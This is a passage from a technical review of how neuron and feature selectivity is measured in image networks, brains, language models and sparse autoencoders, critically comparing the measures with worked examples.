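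The milder standard is still very demanding on this test set. A unit that detects just over half of the Monarchs has about 621 hits, so it must have fewer than 621 false alarms among the 720,295 other images, a false-positive rate below 0.09%. With ten equally common classes, a false-positive rate of up to 5.6% would be low enough. Whether a unit counts as an object detector could therefore depend on the test set.

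Zhou and colleagues may have meant something weaker by "detector". Martin notes that they define a detector only by its score and don't claim that it differs in kind from less selective units. A detector in this sense is a unit whose strongest responses mostly share a theme, and fc6.1199 qualifies easily. Martin objects that readers will still expect a "bus detector" to respond strongly to buses and weakly to everything else.

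The criticism of the scores themselves was disputed less. Martin reports that Leavitt and Morcos discussed the limitations of CSI and precision that the 2019 paper had raised. They also suggested using as many top images as there are images in the class, as Martin does.

Another way to defend detectors is to measure what a network loses without them. Martin describes a 2018 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responded to wheels. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.2%, but accuracy fell by 41% for Model T Fords, 31% for bicycles and 16% for unicycles. A wheel unit can't have high precision for any one of these classes, yet the network evidently uses it to recognise all three.

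Gale and colleagues accept that removing selective units tends to harm the corresponding classes most. They suggest that such units respond to an unknown feature that is only weakly correlated with the class. For fc6.1199, the feature might be a wing pattern or a combination of colours that is common in Monarch photographs and occasionally appears elsewhere. That would explain why the unit's strongest responses are nearly all to Monarchs while thousands of other images activate it weakly. The unit could be a good detector of a feature that ImageNet doesn't label.

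However, selectivity scores do not reliably show which classes depend on a unit. Martin removed the units of another convolutional network one at a time and found that only 36 of the 704 were specialised, meaning that removing the unit clearly harmed one class and that most of the new errors came from that class. These 36 units were less selective than the network's average. Maximum informedness, the measure Martin recommends, was also often highest for the wrong class. For example, removing one unit lowered accuracy on class 4 by 77 percentage points, but the unit's maximum informedness was highest for class 7.

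## Why the measures rank the same units differently

A real unit such as AlexNet's Monarch unit usually falls short of the ideal in several ways, so it is hard to tell which shortcoming lowers which score. The example units are easier to interpret because B, C, D and E each differ from A in only one respect. The table lists their scores, with maximum informedness calculated for class 1.

| Unit | CSI | Excess kurtosis | Treves-Rolls (S) | Hoyer | Gini | Maximum informedness |
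|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.1 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 95 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| D | 0 | 5.1 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0 |
| E | 0.33 | 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 |

B is first or tied for first on every measure except maximum informedness, where it comes fourth. D is last on CSI and maximum informedness, C is last on kurtosis, and E is last on the other three. Only A always comes first or second, so the choice of measure matters most for units that are selective in some ways and not in others.

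### Which images activate the unit: A and D

Kurtosis and the three sparseness scores don't depend on the order of the responses, so they can't distinguish unit A from unit D, whereas CSI and maximum informedness put the two units at opposite ends of the scale.

That gap depends on the labels as much as on the units. Suppose the ten images that activate D are the only ones taken at night, and another researcher labels the images "night" and "day". D responds to every night image and no day image, so its CSI is 1. A responds to one of the ten night images and nine of the 90 day images, which is a tenth of each, so its CSI is 0. Maximum informedness changes in the same way. A score of 0 therefore means only that the unit has no preference among the labels tested. The label-free scores don't depend on the labelling, so they are useful for choosing units to examine before anyone knows which labels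 would fit.

### How much of the class activates the unit: A and B

Unit A responds to all ten images of class 1, and unit B responds to only one. The table also includes two intermediate units, each with a response of 10 to some images of class 1 and 0 to all other images.

| Active images in class 1 | CSI | Excess kurtosis | Treves-Rolls (S) | Hoyer | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
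| 1 (unit B) | 1 | 95 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 45 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1 | 15 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 10 (unit A) | 1 | 5.1 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1 |

For these units, maximum informedness and the label-free measures give opposite rankings. Each additional class member that activates a unit makes it a better detector and its responses less sparse, but doesn't change its CSI. If the units in a layer differ mainly in how much of their class they respond to, the sparsest units will be the worst detectors, so a researcher shouldn't use sparseness to choose the best ones.

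### A constant floor: A and E

E is A with a floor of 5. For any floor f below 10, CSI is (10 − f)/(10 + f), while kurtosis and maximum informedness are the same as for A.

Even a low floor substantially lowers the other scores. With f = 1, CSI falls from 1 to 0.82, Treves-Rolls from 0.91 to 0.68, Hoyer from 0.76 to 0.47 and Gini from 0.90 to 0.43. Gini falls by more than half because the 90 weak responses add up to 90, nearly as much as the 100 from class 1.

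The unit with a floor of 1 also shows that CSI and Treves-Rolls can rank two units in opposite orders. It scores higher than C on CSI (0.82 against 0.80) but lower on Treves-Rolls (0.68 against 0.81). CSI reduces the responses outside the favourite class to their average, which is about the same for both units (1 for the unit with the floor and 1.11 for C). Treves-Rolls also depends on how the activity is distributed. C's activity comes entirely from strong responses, so its mean square is 20, compared with 10.9 for the other unit, although their overall means are almost equal (2 and 1.9).

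### A second class: A and C

All six measures place C below A, but for different reasons. The label-free scores are lower because C responds to 20 images instead of ten, and they would be just as low if all 20 belonged to one class. CSI and maximum informedness are lower because half of those images are outside class 1. If classes 1 and 2 shared the label "pet", both of these scores would rise to 1 and the label-free scores would not change, so C's CSI (now 0.80) would no longer be close to its Treves-Rolls score (0.81).

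The measures differ in the reason for the penalty, and even more in its size. Kurtosis falls by 95%, from 5.1 to 0.25, but maximum informedness falls by only 11%. E scores the same as A on both of these measures, so it ranks above C on them, but it ranks below C on the other four.

### Four measures of face selectivity in one network

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, found disagreements of this kind in a trained network. They used a version of VGG-16 that had learned both to recognise individual faces and to name kinds of object. They applied four measures, each with its own cut-off for calling something face-selective:

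- a face selectivity index above 0.3, which means that the mean response to faces is at least 1.86 times the mean response to other things
- a d-prime above 0.65
- a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the ranks of the responses instead of their sizes, with p below 0.001
- a t-test between faces and each of several other categories, all of which had to be significant at 5% after correction for multiple testing.

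Lado and Dobs applied the measures to single positions in the feature maps, which they call units, and also to whole feature maps. For single positions, the face selectivity index labeled the most as face-selective, up to 20% of them in a layer, while the other three measures never labeled more than 3%. For whole maps, d-prime labeled the most, up to 35%.

The differences between A, B and E suggest why the order changed. A single position covers a small part of the image, so it may respond to few images of any kind, as B does. Suppose its response is 10 for 10% of faces and 5% of other images, and 0 for the rest. Its face selectivity index is 0.33, which passes, but its d-prime is only 0.19. A whole map is more like E, because nearly every image activates it somewhere. If a map's mean response is 10 for faces and 7 for other images, with a standard deviation of 3 in both groups, its d-prime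 of 1 passes easily, but its index is only 0.18. Lado and Dobs didn't test this explanation.

The number of selective maps also depended on how each map was reduced to one number. Taking the mean over positions consistently gave fewer than taking the maximum or the Euclidean length.

The percentages partly reflect the cut-offs, since there is no reason to treat an index of 0.3 as equivalent to a d-prime of 0.65. The d-prime cut-off of 0.2 that Shi and colleagues used would have counted more of the network's units as selective. Comparing rankings avoids this problem. In the last convolutional layer, d-prime, the t-test and the Wilcoxon test ranked the maps similarly, but the face selectivity index ranked them differently.

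Three of the four measures are closely related, so their agreement against the fourth is not three independent results. With two groups of n images each, the t-value is d-prime multiplied by √(n/2), so for a single comparison the two must rank units identically. The Wilcoxon test also depends on how far the two groups of responses overlap. Only the face selectivity index does not depend on the spread of the responses, and only it falls when every response is raised by the same amount.

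Lado and Dobs then compared these rankings with one based on lesioning, which means removing maps and measuring the damage to face recognition. The face selectivity index matched the lesioning ranking most closely, with a rank correlation of −0.29. The correlation is presumably negative because rank 1 is the most important map. It accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks, so even the best of the four measures was a poor guide to which maps matter most for face recognition.

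For each of the four measures, Lado and Dobs trained a simple classifier to identify 100 people from the activations of 96 selected maps, the smallest number that any of the measures had marked. Accuracy was very similar for all four sets, and they conclude that the measures capture comparable task-relevant information. That may be true, but they give no result for 96 maps chosen at random. In a network trained to recognise faces, almost any 96 maps from the last convolutional layer might do well.

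Lado and Dobs also compared a second network, trained on the same two tasks, with its initial state, in which all the weights were random. From the seventh convolutional layer onwards, the four measures agreed more after training than before, and agreement increased with depth only in the trained network. A plausible reason is that untrained units have weak preferences, so differences in sparseness and floor largely determine their ranks. Most formulas will detect a strong preference for faces. If so, low agreement among the measures may mean that the units have no clear preference. This evidence comes from one network design and one category.

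### Training a network to have a high CSI

The disagreements so far arose in networks not trained to score well on a selectivity measure. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added the average CSI of a network's units to its training objective, with a weight α. A positive α rewards high CSI and a negative α penalises it. To check that the effect wasn't specific to CSI, they also measured precision, using as many top images as there are test images per class (1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet).

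Penalising CSI consistently lowered precision. Rewarding it consistently raised precision in ResNet18, trained on Tiny ImageNet. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, precision followed CSI while α was small, but less consistently at large positive values.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that some units reached a high CSI by going nearly silent. They give the example of a unit that responds to ten cats and to nothing else. Its CSI is 1, but its precision is only 0.11:

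1. The ten cats take the first ten of the 1,000 places.
2. The other 990 places go to images with an activation of zero, which are all tied.
3. Of the 9,990 tied images, 990 are cats, so a random choice among them adds about 98 more cats.
4. Precision is (10 + 98)/1,000, or 0.11, barely above the minimum of 0.10 for ten equal classes.

This result depends on filling all 1,000 places, even if some of the images are inactive. Martin's version of precision leaves out inactive images, so the same unit would score 1 and the problem would not show.

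Some evidence supports this explanation. As α rose, ResNet20 developed more units that stayed silent for at least half of the images. In ResNet18, where precision kept following CSI, such units made up more than a tenth of the total only at extreme α values of 10 or more. Training batch by batch may also favour rare responses directly, because a unit that responds to only one image in a batch scores 1 for that batch.

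Completely dead units also became more common in ResNet20, but they are a less likely cause. A dead unit has a CSI of 0 and, if ties are broken at random, a precision close to the minimum, so dead units would lower both averages.

### What a small set of pictures leaves out

The choice of test inputs can mislead as much as the choice of formula, because an experiment measures a unit's responses only to the inputs it includes. In a well-known example, a neuron in a patient's hippocampus responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of about 80 pictures of other people, places and animals. In an experiment the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. Zimmer (2009), in a magazine article about this research, similarly points out that a "Halle Berry" neuron might have responded to many pictures that were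 not among the 100 or so in the experiment.

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated how many things a neuron in this region responds to. They treated each neuron as either responding or not responding to a picture, and assumed that all neurons respond to the same share *a* of everything the patient knows. Starting with every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, they used Bayes' rule to find which values best fitted the data from 34 recording sessions, with 1,425 units in total and an average of 88 pictures per session.

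The average estimate of *a* was 0.54% when a response had to be at least five standard deviations above the neuron's baseline, and 1.2% when the cut-off was three. Using the lower figure, and assuming that an adult can recognise between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, Waydo and colleagues calculated that each neuron responds to 50–150 of them.

Yet a test with 88 pictures will usually make such a neuron look far more selective. If it responds to 0.54% of things, it has a 62% chance of responding to none of the pictures, a 30% chance of responding to exactly one and an 8% chance of responding to more. Of the neurons that respond to any picture, 78% respond to only one and seem selective for it alone. With 1,000 pictures, the figure would be about 2%.

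The neurons that responded were less selective than the model predicted. For a typical session with 42 units, the model predicted that about 16 would respond to at least one picture, with 1.3 pictures each. On average, only 7.9 did, and together they responded to 16.4 different pictures, or at least 2.1 each. Waydo and colleagues say their model agrees very well with the recordings, but it predicted twice as many responsive neurons as they found. Neurons probably differ in *a*, with some responding to almost nothing and others to considerably more than 0.54% of things.

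The size of the test set affects some measures much more than others. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to 108 of the 20,000 things a patient knows (0.54%), and only one of those 108 appears in the 88 test pictures. The table compares the neuron's scores on the 88 pictures with its scores on all 20,000 things, using one picture per thing and treating each thing as a class.

| Measure | 88 pictures | All 20,000 things |
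|---|---|---|
| CSI | 1 | 0.99 |
| Treves-Rolls (S) | 1 | 0.99 |
| Hoyer | 1 | 0.93 |
| Gini | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Excess kurtosis | 83 | 180 |
| Maximum informedness | 1 | 0.99 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.009 |

CSI, maximum informedness and the sparseness scores hardly change on the small set, and kurtosis is too low. Only precision is badly inflated. Every response on the small set is to Jennifer Aniston, say, but 107 other things in the patient's life activate the neuron just as strongly. "This neuron responds only to Jennifer Aniston" is a claim about precision, which is the least reliable of these measures on a small test set.

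Some features of these experiments instead bias the estimate of *a* upwards, so Waydo and colleagues regard it as an upper limit. The pictures showed celebrities, landmarks and relatives, which may activate more neurons than less familiar things would, and electrodes miss neurons that stay silent for the whole session. But some of the unresponsive neurons they recorded may have nothing to do with recognising objects, and leaving out half of them raised the estimates to 0.9% and 1.8%.

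### The dispute over grandmother cells

This uncertainty matters in a long-running dispute about whether the brain has grandmother cells. Bowers (2009) argued that single-neuron recordings don't support the usual view that each neuron helps to represent many things, and that researchers should take grandmother cells seriously. In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) replied that it is hard to sort real neurons into "distributed", "localist" and "grandmother" coding. They see these as points on a continuum and suggest using a sparseness measure to describe where a code lies on it.

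In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers argues that critics keep attacking a theory nobody holds. For Bowers, a grandmother cell responds most strongly to one familiar category but may respond more weakly to similar things, and the brain identifies the category when the cell's firing passes some threshold. On this account, a weaker response to Lisa Kudrow need not count against a Jennifer Aniston cell.

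Bowers uses the same definition to answer the objection that the brain has too few neurons for everything a person might see. Plaut and McClelland had pointed out that there can't be a neuron for a particular tulip on McClelland's dining table. Bowers replies that a cell for tulips in general is enough, unless McClelland can tell that tulip from others. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland also argue that Bowers takes too narrow a view of distributed codes. If a distributed code can include highly selective neurons, finding such neurons doesn't decide between the two theories.

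Researchers can test whether a unit meets Bowers's definition, but only with many stimuli. The definition requires the same complete separation as a localist unit, so a single stronger response to something else rules the unit out, and a small experiment will probably miss that response. Suppose ten of the 20,000 things a patient knows activate an "Aniston" neuron more strongly than Aniston does. A random set of 88 pictures of things the patient knows has a 96% chance of including none of those ten. The chance is lower if the researchers deliberately include people similar to Aniston, so testing her co-stars is more informative than adding more landmarks.

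A sparseness measure removes the need to decide what counts as a grandmother cell, as Quian Quiroga and Kreiman intend, but it has its own difficulties. If all 20,000 things were tested, a neuron that responds to one of them would have a Treves-Rolls score of 1, and a neuron that responds to 108 would have a score of 0.995. The share *a* separates them better, at 0.005% and 0.54%, but estimates of it for a single neuron are very uncertain. By the formula that Waydo and colleagues use for individual neurons, a neuron that responds to one of 100 pictures could have any *a* up to about 4.6%, or 920 of the 20,000 things, at 95% probability. Sparseness also doesn't show whether a neuron responds more strongly to one category than to the rest, which is what Bowers's theory is about.

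An unsuitable set of stimuli can also hide selectivity. Bowers criticises a 2017 study that claimed to rule out cells for individual faces after finding none in monkeys shown unfamiliar human faces. The theory that such cells exist concerns familiar categories, so it doesn't predict that a monkey would have a cell for a person it doesn't know.

No experiment can show a neuron every possible image. Kreiman (2019), in *What do neurons really want?*, calculates that a patch of 100 × 100 black or white pixels allows about 10^3,010 different images. Researchers therefore tend to choose stimuli that worked in earlier studies, everyday objects, or stimuli they found by accident to excite a neuron. Kreiman concludes that the best stimulus for neurons in the visual cortex is still unknown.

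Lehky and colleagues are more optimistic about inferotemporal cortex. They infer from the shape of the response distributions that each neuron's critical feature is simple enough to have a good chance of appearing in a limited set of images. The two views differ partly because Lehky and colleagues extrapolated from photographs of objects, while Kreiman has all possible images in mind. Even if a small set contains a strong stimulus for every neuron, it can still omit most of the other stimuli that activate each neuron equally well.

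Researchers can test more images by using a model of the brain in place of the brain itself. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* trained network-based models to predict the responses of three human brain regions that seem to prefer faces, places and bodies, then used them to screen about 3.5 million photographs, far more than anyone could view in a scanner. The images with the highest predicted responses were faces for the face region, and places and bodies for the other two. Images from other categories would have counted against the regions' selectivity. The test relies on the models' predictions being accurate for unusual images, and it concerns only the strongest responses, so a region could pass it and still respond moderately to many other things.

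## Measuring selectivity in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, and each unit has an activation at each token. The response matrix has one row per token, or one row per text if the researcher keeps a single value for each text, such as the activation at its last token. Unlike in the image networks described so far, activations can be negative, and the inputs do not come with a ready-made list of classes.

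### Class selectivity with negative activations

The CSI divides by the sum of two means, and a negative mean makes that sum too small. Suppose a unit averages 0.10 for its favourite class and −0.05 for the others. Its CSI is 0.15/0.05 = 3, although the intended maximum is 1. If the others average −0.09, the CSI is 0.19/0.01 = 19, although the gap between the means has grown by only about a quarter. At −0.10 the formula divides by zero, and at −0.11 the CSI is −21.

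Such means are realistic, because GELU outputs can be as low as about −0.17. Many newer models multiply the output of a similar function by a second weighted sum, so their activations can take any negative value.

The table compares four repairs on four invented units, with class 1 as the class of interest. F and G are the units just described, H stays positive, and J falls for class 1 instead of rising. The shift adds 0.17 to every mean, so no GELU unit's mean can be negative. For d-prime, the standard deviation is 0.05 in both groups.

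| Unit | Class 1 mean | Mean of the others | CSI | Clipped at zero | Absolute values | Shifted | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.10 | −0.05 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 3.0 |
| G | 0.10 | −0.09 | 19 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 3.8 |
| H | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.6 |
| J | −0.10 | 0.02 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.67 | −0.46 | −2.4 |

Clipping turns negative values into zeros, so F and G tie. The score also depends on whether the researcher clips before or after averaging the responses. If half of a unit's responses outside class 1 are 0.05 and half are −0.15, their mean is −0.05, and clipping that mean to 0 gives a score of 1. Clipping the responses first raises the mean to 0.025 and lowers the score to 0.60.

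Using absolute values ranks H above F and F above G, the reverse of their order by distance between the means. It also gives J the same score as H. That makes sense only if a strong negative activation affects the next layer as much as a strong positive one, which is plausible for gated units but less so for GELU units.

Shifting restores the order G, F, H, but the scores depend on the constant. Adding 1 instead of 0.17 would put all three scores below 0.1. Using each unit's own minimum would make the score depend on a single input, as it does for sparseness. D-prime needs no constant, which makes it the safest of the four, but it agrees with shifting here only because the units have equal spreads. If H's standard deviation were 0.01, its d-prime would be 8 and it would rank first.

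Squaring activations also removes their signs. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) divide a neuron's mean squared activation on one cluster of inputs by the sum of its mean squared activations over all clusters. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a neuron that responds equally to K clusters gets 1/K. With ten classes and no variation within them, F scores 0.31, G scores 0.12, and H and J both score 0.74. The ranking is the same as with absolute values.

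Abedsoltan and colleagues trained small networks on artificial regression data with 25 clusters, so a neuron that responds equally to every cluster scores 0.04. They looked for neurons whose incoming weights line up with the features of one cluster. In the GELU network, 78% of active neurons met that condition, compared with 16% in the ReLU network. However, these neurons scored an average of 0.44 in the GELU network and 0.65 in the ReLU network. The GELU network is therefore more specialised when judged by weights, but its specialised neurons respond less exclusively.

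### Choosing a concept and a contrast set

A researcher measuring selectivity in a language model has to choose a concept, collect texts that show it, and collect other texts, called the contrast set, to compare them with. The choice of contrast set can determine the result.

Dravid and colleagues provide a clear example. They took two neurons from a 6.9-billion-parameter model, both of which respond to JavaScript in a general collection of text. They then used each neuron to search a collection of functions in six programming languages, keeping the functions with the highest activations until they had as many tokens as the JavaScript part contains. They scored the selection by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

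F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One neuron scored 0.98 and the other 0.09, compared with 0.06 for a random selection. The weaker neuron seems to respond to web-programming syntax in general, and much of the text it selected was PHP. If the neurons had been tested only against ordinary prose, both could have looked like JavaScript detectors.

### Average precision

Measures that use only the order of the activations avoid the problem of negative values. Average precision is the usual choice for language models. The researcher ranks the texts from highest to lowest activation, computes the precision at the rank of each text that shows the concept, and averages the results. If three of ten texts show the concept and rank 1st, 2nd and 5th, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the average is 0.87.

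With ties broken at random, the example units A and E have an average precision of 1 for class 1, C has about 0.57, B 0.24 and D 0.13. B scores below 1 because it misses nine images, and C because it also responds to a second class.

A unit that has nothing to do with the concept doesn't score 0. Among its top k texts, the expected share that show the concept is the base rate, whatever k is, so the average also comes out close to the base rate. In small sets it is somewhat higher, because each text with the concept counts towards the precision at its own place. For n such texts among N, the expected score of a random ranking is

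[H + (n − 1)(N − H)/(N − 1)] / N, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

This gives 0.101 for 1,000 texts among 10,000 and 0.14 for 10 among 100, so D's 0.13 is no better than chance. Readers need the base rate to interpret an average precision, because 0.5 is no better than chance if half of the texts show the concept but excellent if one in a thousand does.

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff used average precision in 2020 to find "expert" units in transformers. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, follow this approach to look for neurons that respond to personality traits. Their texts are the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits, such as extraversion. They placed each statement in a prompt that asks for the trait, and recorded each neuron's weighted sum at the last token, before the nonlinear function. Recording before this function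 can affect even a measure based on ranks, because GELU doesn't preserve the order of negative sums. It turns −0.75 into −0.17 but −3 into −0.004, so the lower sum gets the higher output.

With 12 statements per trait, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.25. Harada and Hamada selected neurons by rank instead of requiring a minimum score, and in one analysis they took the best 1,000 for each trait from Llama 3 8B, which has 458,752 neurons of this kind. If all of these neurons ranked the statements at random, the best 1,000 by area under the ROC curve would still have areas of at least 0.77. With only 60 statements, being among the top 1,000 is therefore weak evidence that any one neuron is selective. The selected neurons did cluster in layers 6–11 and 16–19, which suggests that they were not all selected by chance, but neurons in the same layer share inputs, so chance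 effects can cluster by layer too.

Chance also complicates their finding that different traits have different neurons. For every pair of traits, the top 10% of neurons for one trait overlapped with the top 10% for the other far less than two random selections would. However, a neuron that ranks the extraversion statements high has to rank the others lower on average. If every neuron's ranking of the statements were random and the researcher selected neurons by area, the overlap would be only about 0.4 times that of random selections.

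Better evidence comes from changing the activations. Harada and Hamada took the top 30% of neurons for a trait in layer 16 and set each to the 99th percentile of its activations on statements about that trait. They also set the neurons for the statement's true trait to the 1st percentile of their activations on statements about other traits. A simple classifier applied to the layer then switched to the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. But changing layer 16 alone had almost no effect on the model's own answers, and changing the top 30% across the whole model succeeded about half of the time at best. These results concern very large groups of neurons, most of which could be only slightly selective.

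### Word form and word sense

A neuron that is active for both "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside looks polysemantic, meaning that it seems to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, propose that many such neurons simply respond to the word's spelling.

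One study used 407 words with several meanings, taken from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the sense of each word. It compared the neurons active for the same word in two senses with those active for two different words that share a sense. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, shared spelling produced more overlap than shared meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity of the activations was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for different words with the same sense. The advantage of spelling shrank with depth. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, measured as a fraction of the range between unrelated pairs and pairs that share both word and sense.

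For single neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa use an index that amounts to the absolute value of d-prime between sentences that use a word in one sense and sentences that use it in another. They call a neuron sense-selective if its index is above 2, and sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median. If responses are normally distributed, a neuron at the upper cut-off responds more to a random sentence with its preferred sense than to a random sentence with the other sense 92% of the time, and a neuron at the lower cut-off does so 64% of the time. They describe these cut-offs as the conventional values for large and small effects, but the usual values are 0.8 for a large effect and 0.2 for a small one.

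Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for "form detectors", neurons that respond consistently to a given word and more strongly to it than to other words. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective, with the rest in between. They consider this an independent check because finding form detectors requires no sense labels, but the consistency requirement makes it less independent by excluding most sense-selective neurons. A neuron that responds to only one sense of "bank", for example, responds inconsistently to the word as a whole.

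Small samples also make the index noisy, since some senses may have had as few as five sentences. With five per sense and normally distributed responses, a neuron with no preference exceeds 0.5 about 45% of the time and exceeds 2 about 1.3% of the time. Sense-selective neurons made up less than 1% of the total, so chance could account for many of them. The noise also hides sense-blind neurons, which are probably more common than the index suggests.

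An experiment by Ait Hou and Hwa supports the idea that at least some sense-selective neurons are genuine. They replaced the activations of chosen GPT-2 neurons with each neuron's average and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Replacing the neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Replacing the neurons selective for the other sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with their own sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the first. Replacing an equal number of sense-blind neurons changed perplexity by less than 0.2 on either kind of sentence.

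The index also classes 18–36% of the sparse-autoencoder features that are active for these words as sense-blind. One feature responds about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form. But it is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it is very unlikely to track the spelling of any particular word. A low index shows only that a unit doesn't separate two senses, which is true of a unit that responds to nearly everything as well as one that detects the word "bank".

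### Neurons shared across models of different sizes

Dravid and colleagues study how selectivity changes with model size using Rosetta Neurons, which are neurons that two models share. They run the same text through both models and correlate the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated neuron. The number of matches grows as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons has only three to five times as many shared ones. In the Pythia family, matching two training runs of the same model gave 517 shared neurons out of 3,072 (17%) in the smallest size tested and 5,178 out of 98,304 (5%) in the largest.

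Their main result for language models is that shared neurons become more selective as models get larger, while other neurons hardly change. They measured selectivity by excess kurtosis over the vocabulary, which, as in the study by Gurnee and colleagues, describes a neuron's effects and not what activates it. In three model families, average excess kurtosis rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero, the value for a random direction, for the other neurons.

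Dravid and colleagues also analysed responses, computing the excess kurtosis of each neuron's weighted sum over its inputs, and found the same pattern in Pythia and in a family of image models. Matching by correlation favours neurons with rare strong responses, so we would expect shared neurons to differ from the others. The rise with model size is harder to explain this way. Shared neurons make up a smaller fraction of the total in larger models, so stricter selection could raise their average. But the neurons that no longer qualified would then raise the average of the rest, which stayed flat or fell slightly.

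For image models, they also showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As model size increased, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" for a larger fraction of shared neurons and a smaller fraction of the others. The fraction of "yes" answers also fell when they showed it more images per neuron, but the gap between the two groups remained.

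Together, the measurements support the claim that shared neurons in larger models have rarer, stronger peaks and more coherent top inputs. They don't show that these neurons respond to every example of the concept. The JavaScript neuron comes close to doing so, but it is one hand-picked case.

### Similarity in place of labels

Asking a model to judge a unit's top inputs is one way to do without labels. A cheaper way is to measure how similar those inputs are to one another. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, report two such scores, which they adapted from work by Dreyer and colleagues. They apply them to an image model, but the method would work for text with a different encoder:

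1. Collect the 30 images that activate the unit most.
2. Use CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, to turn each image into a vector.
3. Average the cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors. This is Clarity, and higher is better.
4. Divide the vectors into two groups with a standard clustering method, and subtract the similarity of the groups' centres from 1. This is the Polysemanticity score, and lower is better.

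Suppose two dog images or two violin images have a similarity of 0.8, and a dog image and a violin image have a similarity of 0.5. A unit whose top images are 15 dogs and 15 violins has a Clarity of 0.64 and a Polysemanticity score of 0.39. A unit with 29 dogs and one violin has a much better Clarity, 0.78, but a worse Polysemanticity score, 0.44, if the clustering puts the violin in its own group. The Polysemanticity score measures how far apart the groups are and ignores how many images each contains, so a single odd image can largely determine it.

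Both scores have the same limitation as top-60 precision, because they ignore everything outside the top 30. A unit that responds to only 30 dogs gets the same scores as one that responds to every dog in the dataset if their top 30 images are the same.

Even as measures of coherence, they can disagree with other assessments. Bağcı and colleagues compared the original units of an image model with the output of eleven methods that try to separate mixed units into purer ones. When three vision-language models judged which of two sets of nine top images was more coherent, a matrix-factorisation method called Semi-NMF won 78% of its comparisons and the original units won 43%. But the original units had higher Clarity, at 59.9% against 55.9%. The Polysemanticity score, where lower is better, slightly favoured Semi-NMF, at 21.7% against 23.5%. The number of images may explain part of the disagreement,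 since a unit's nine strongest images can be more uniform than its 30 strongest.

Bağcı and colleagues also test whether a unit responds when its concept is present. They choose one concept for each unit, use a separate model to estimate how strongly that concept appears in new images, and correlate the unit's predicted activations with its actual ones. The test covers weak responses as well as strong ones, so it can detect a unit that doesn't respond to most examples of its concept. The original units averaged a correlation of 0.10, and their own method, which scored best, averaged 0.34. Even 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a unit's activation, so units with very coherent top images can still be hard to predict from a single concept.

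### How often autoencoder features miss

Researchers usually name a sparse-autoencoder feature after reading the texts that activate it most. Its recall can be tested by writing new texts that fit the name and counting how many activate the feature, but a text that fails to activate it could mean either that the feature is unreliable or that the name is too broad. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by having a language model imitate the activating texts. In early trials, they also gave the model automatically generated descriptions of the features, and the new texts activated the features less often. Recall measured against a feature's published description would therefore probably be lower than their figures.

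They found that larger autoencoders have less reliable features. For a 2-billion-parameter language model, average recall was 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. Recall also fell with size in all seven types of autoencoder they tested. At a fixed size, recall was higher when more features were active at once.

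The averages leave out 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger because of the exclusions described earlier. If the excluded features are less reliable, the true decline is steeper. A feature's interpretability correlated only weakly with its recall (0.24).

One known cause of misses is feature absorption. Training penalises an autoencoder for having many active features, so when a feature for "algebra" is active on a text, a more general feature for "mathematics" may be inactive. The top texts of the "mathematics" feature would still all be about mathematics, so reading them would not show that the feature misses texts about algebra.

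Artificial data make such gaps easier to detect. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from 16,384 known features, matches each autoencoder feature to the known feature it fits best, and computes precision, recall and F1. It counts any activation above zero as a response, which favours recall but can lower precision if a feature has many weak activations. Bağcı and colleagues therefore repeated some measurements in their own tests on language models with cut-offs of 25%, 50% and 75% of each feature's maximum activation.

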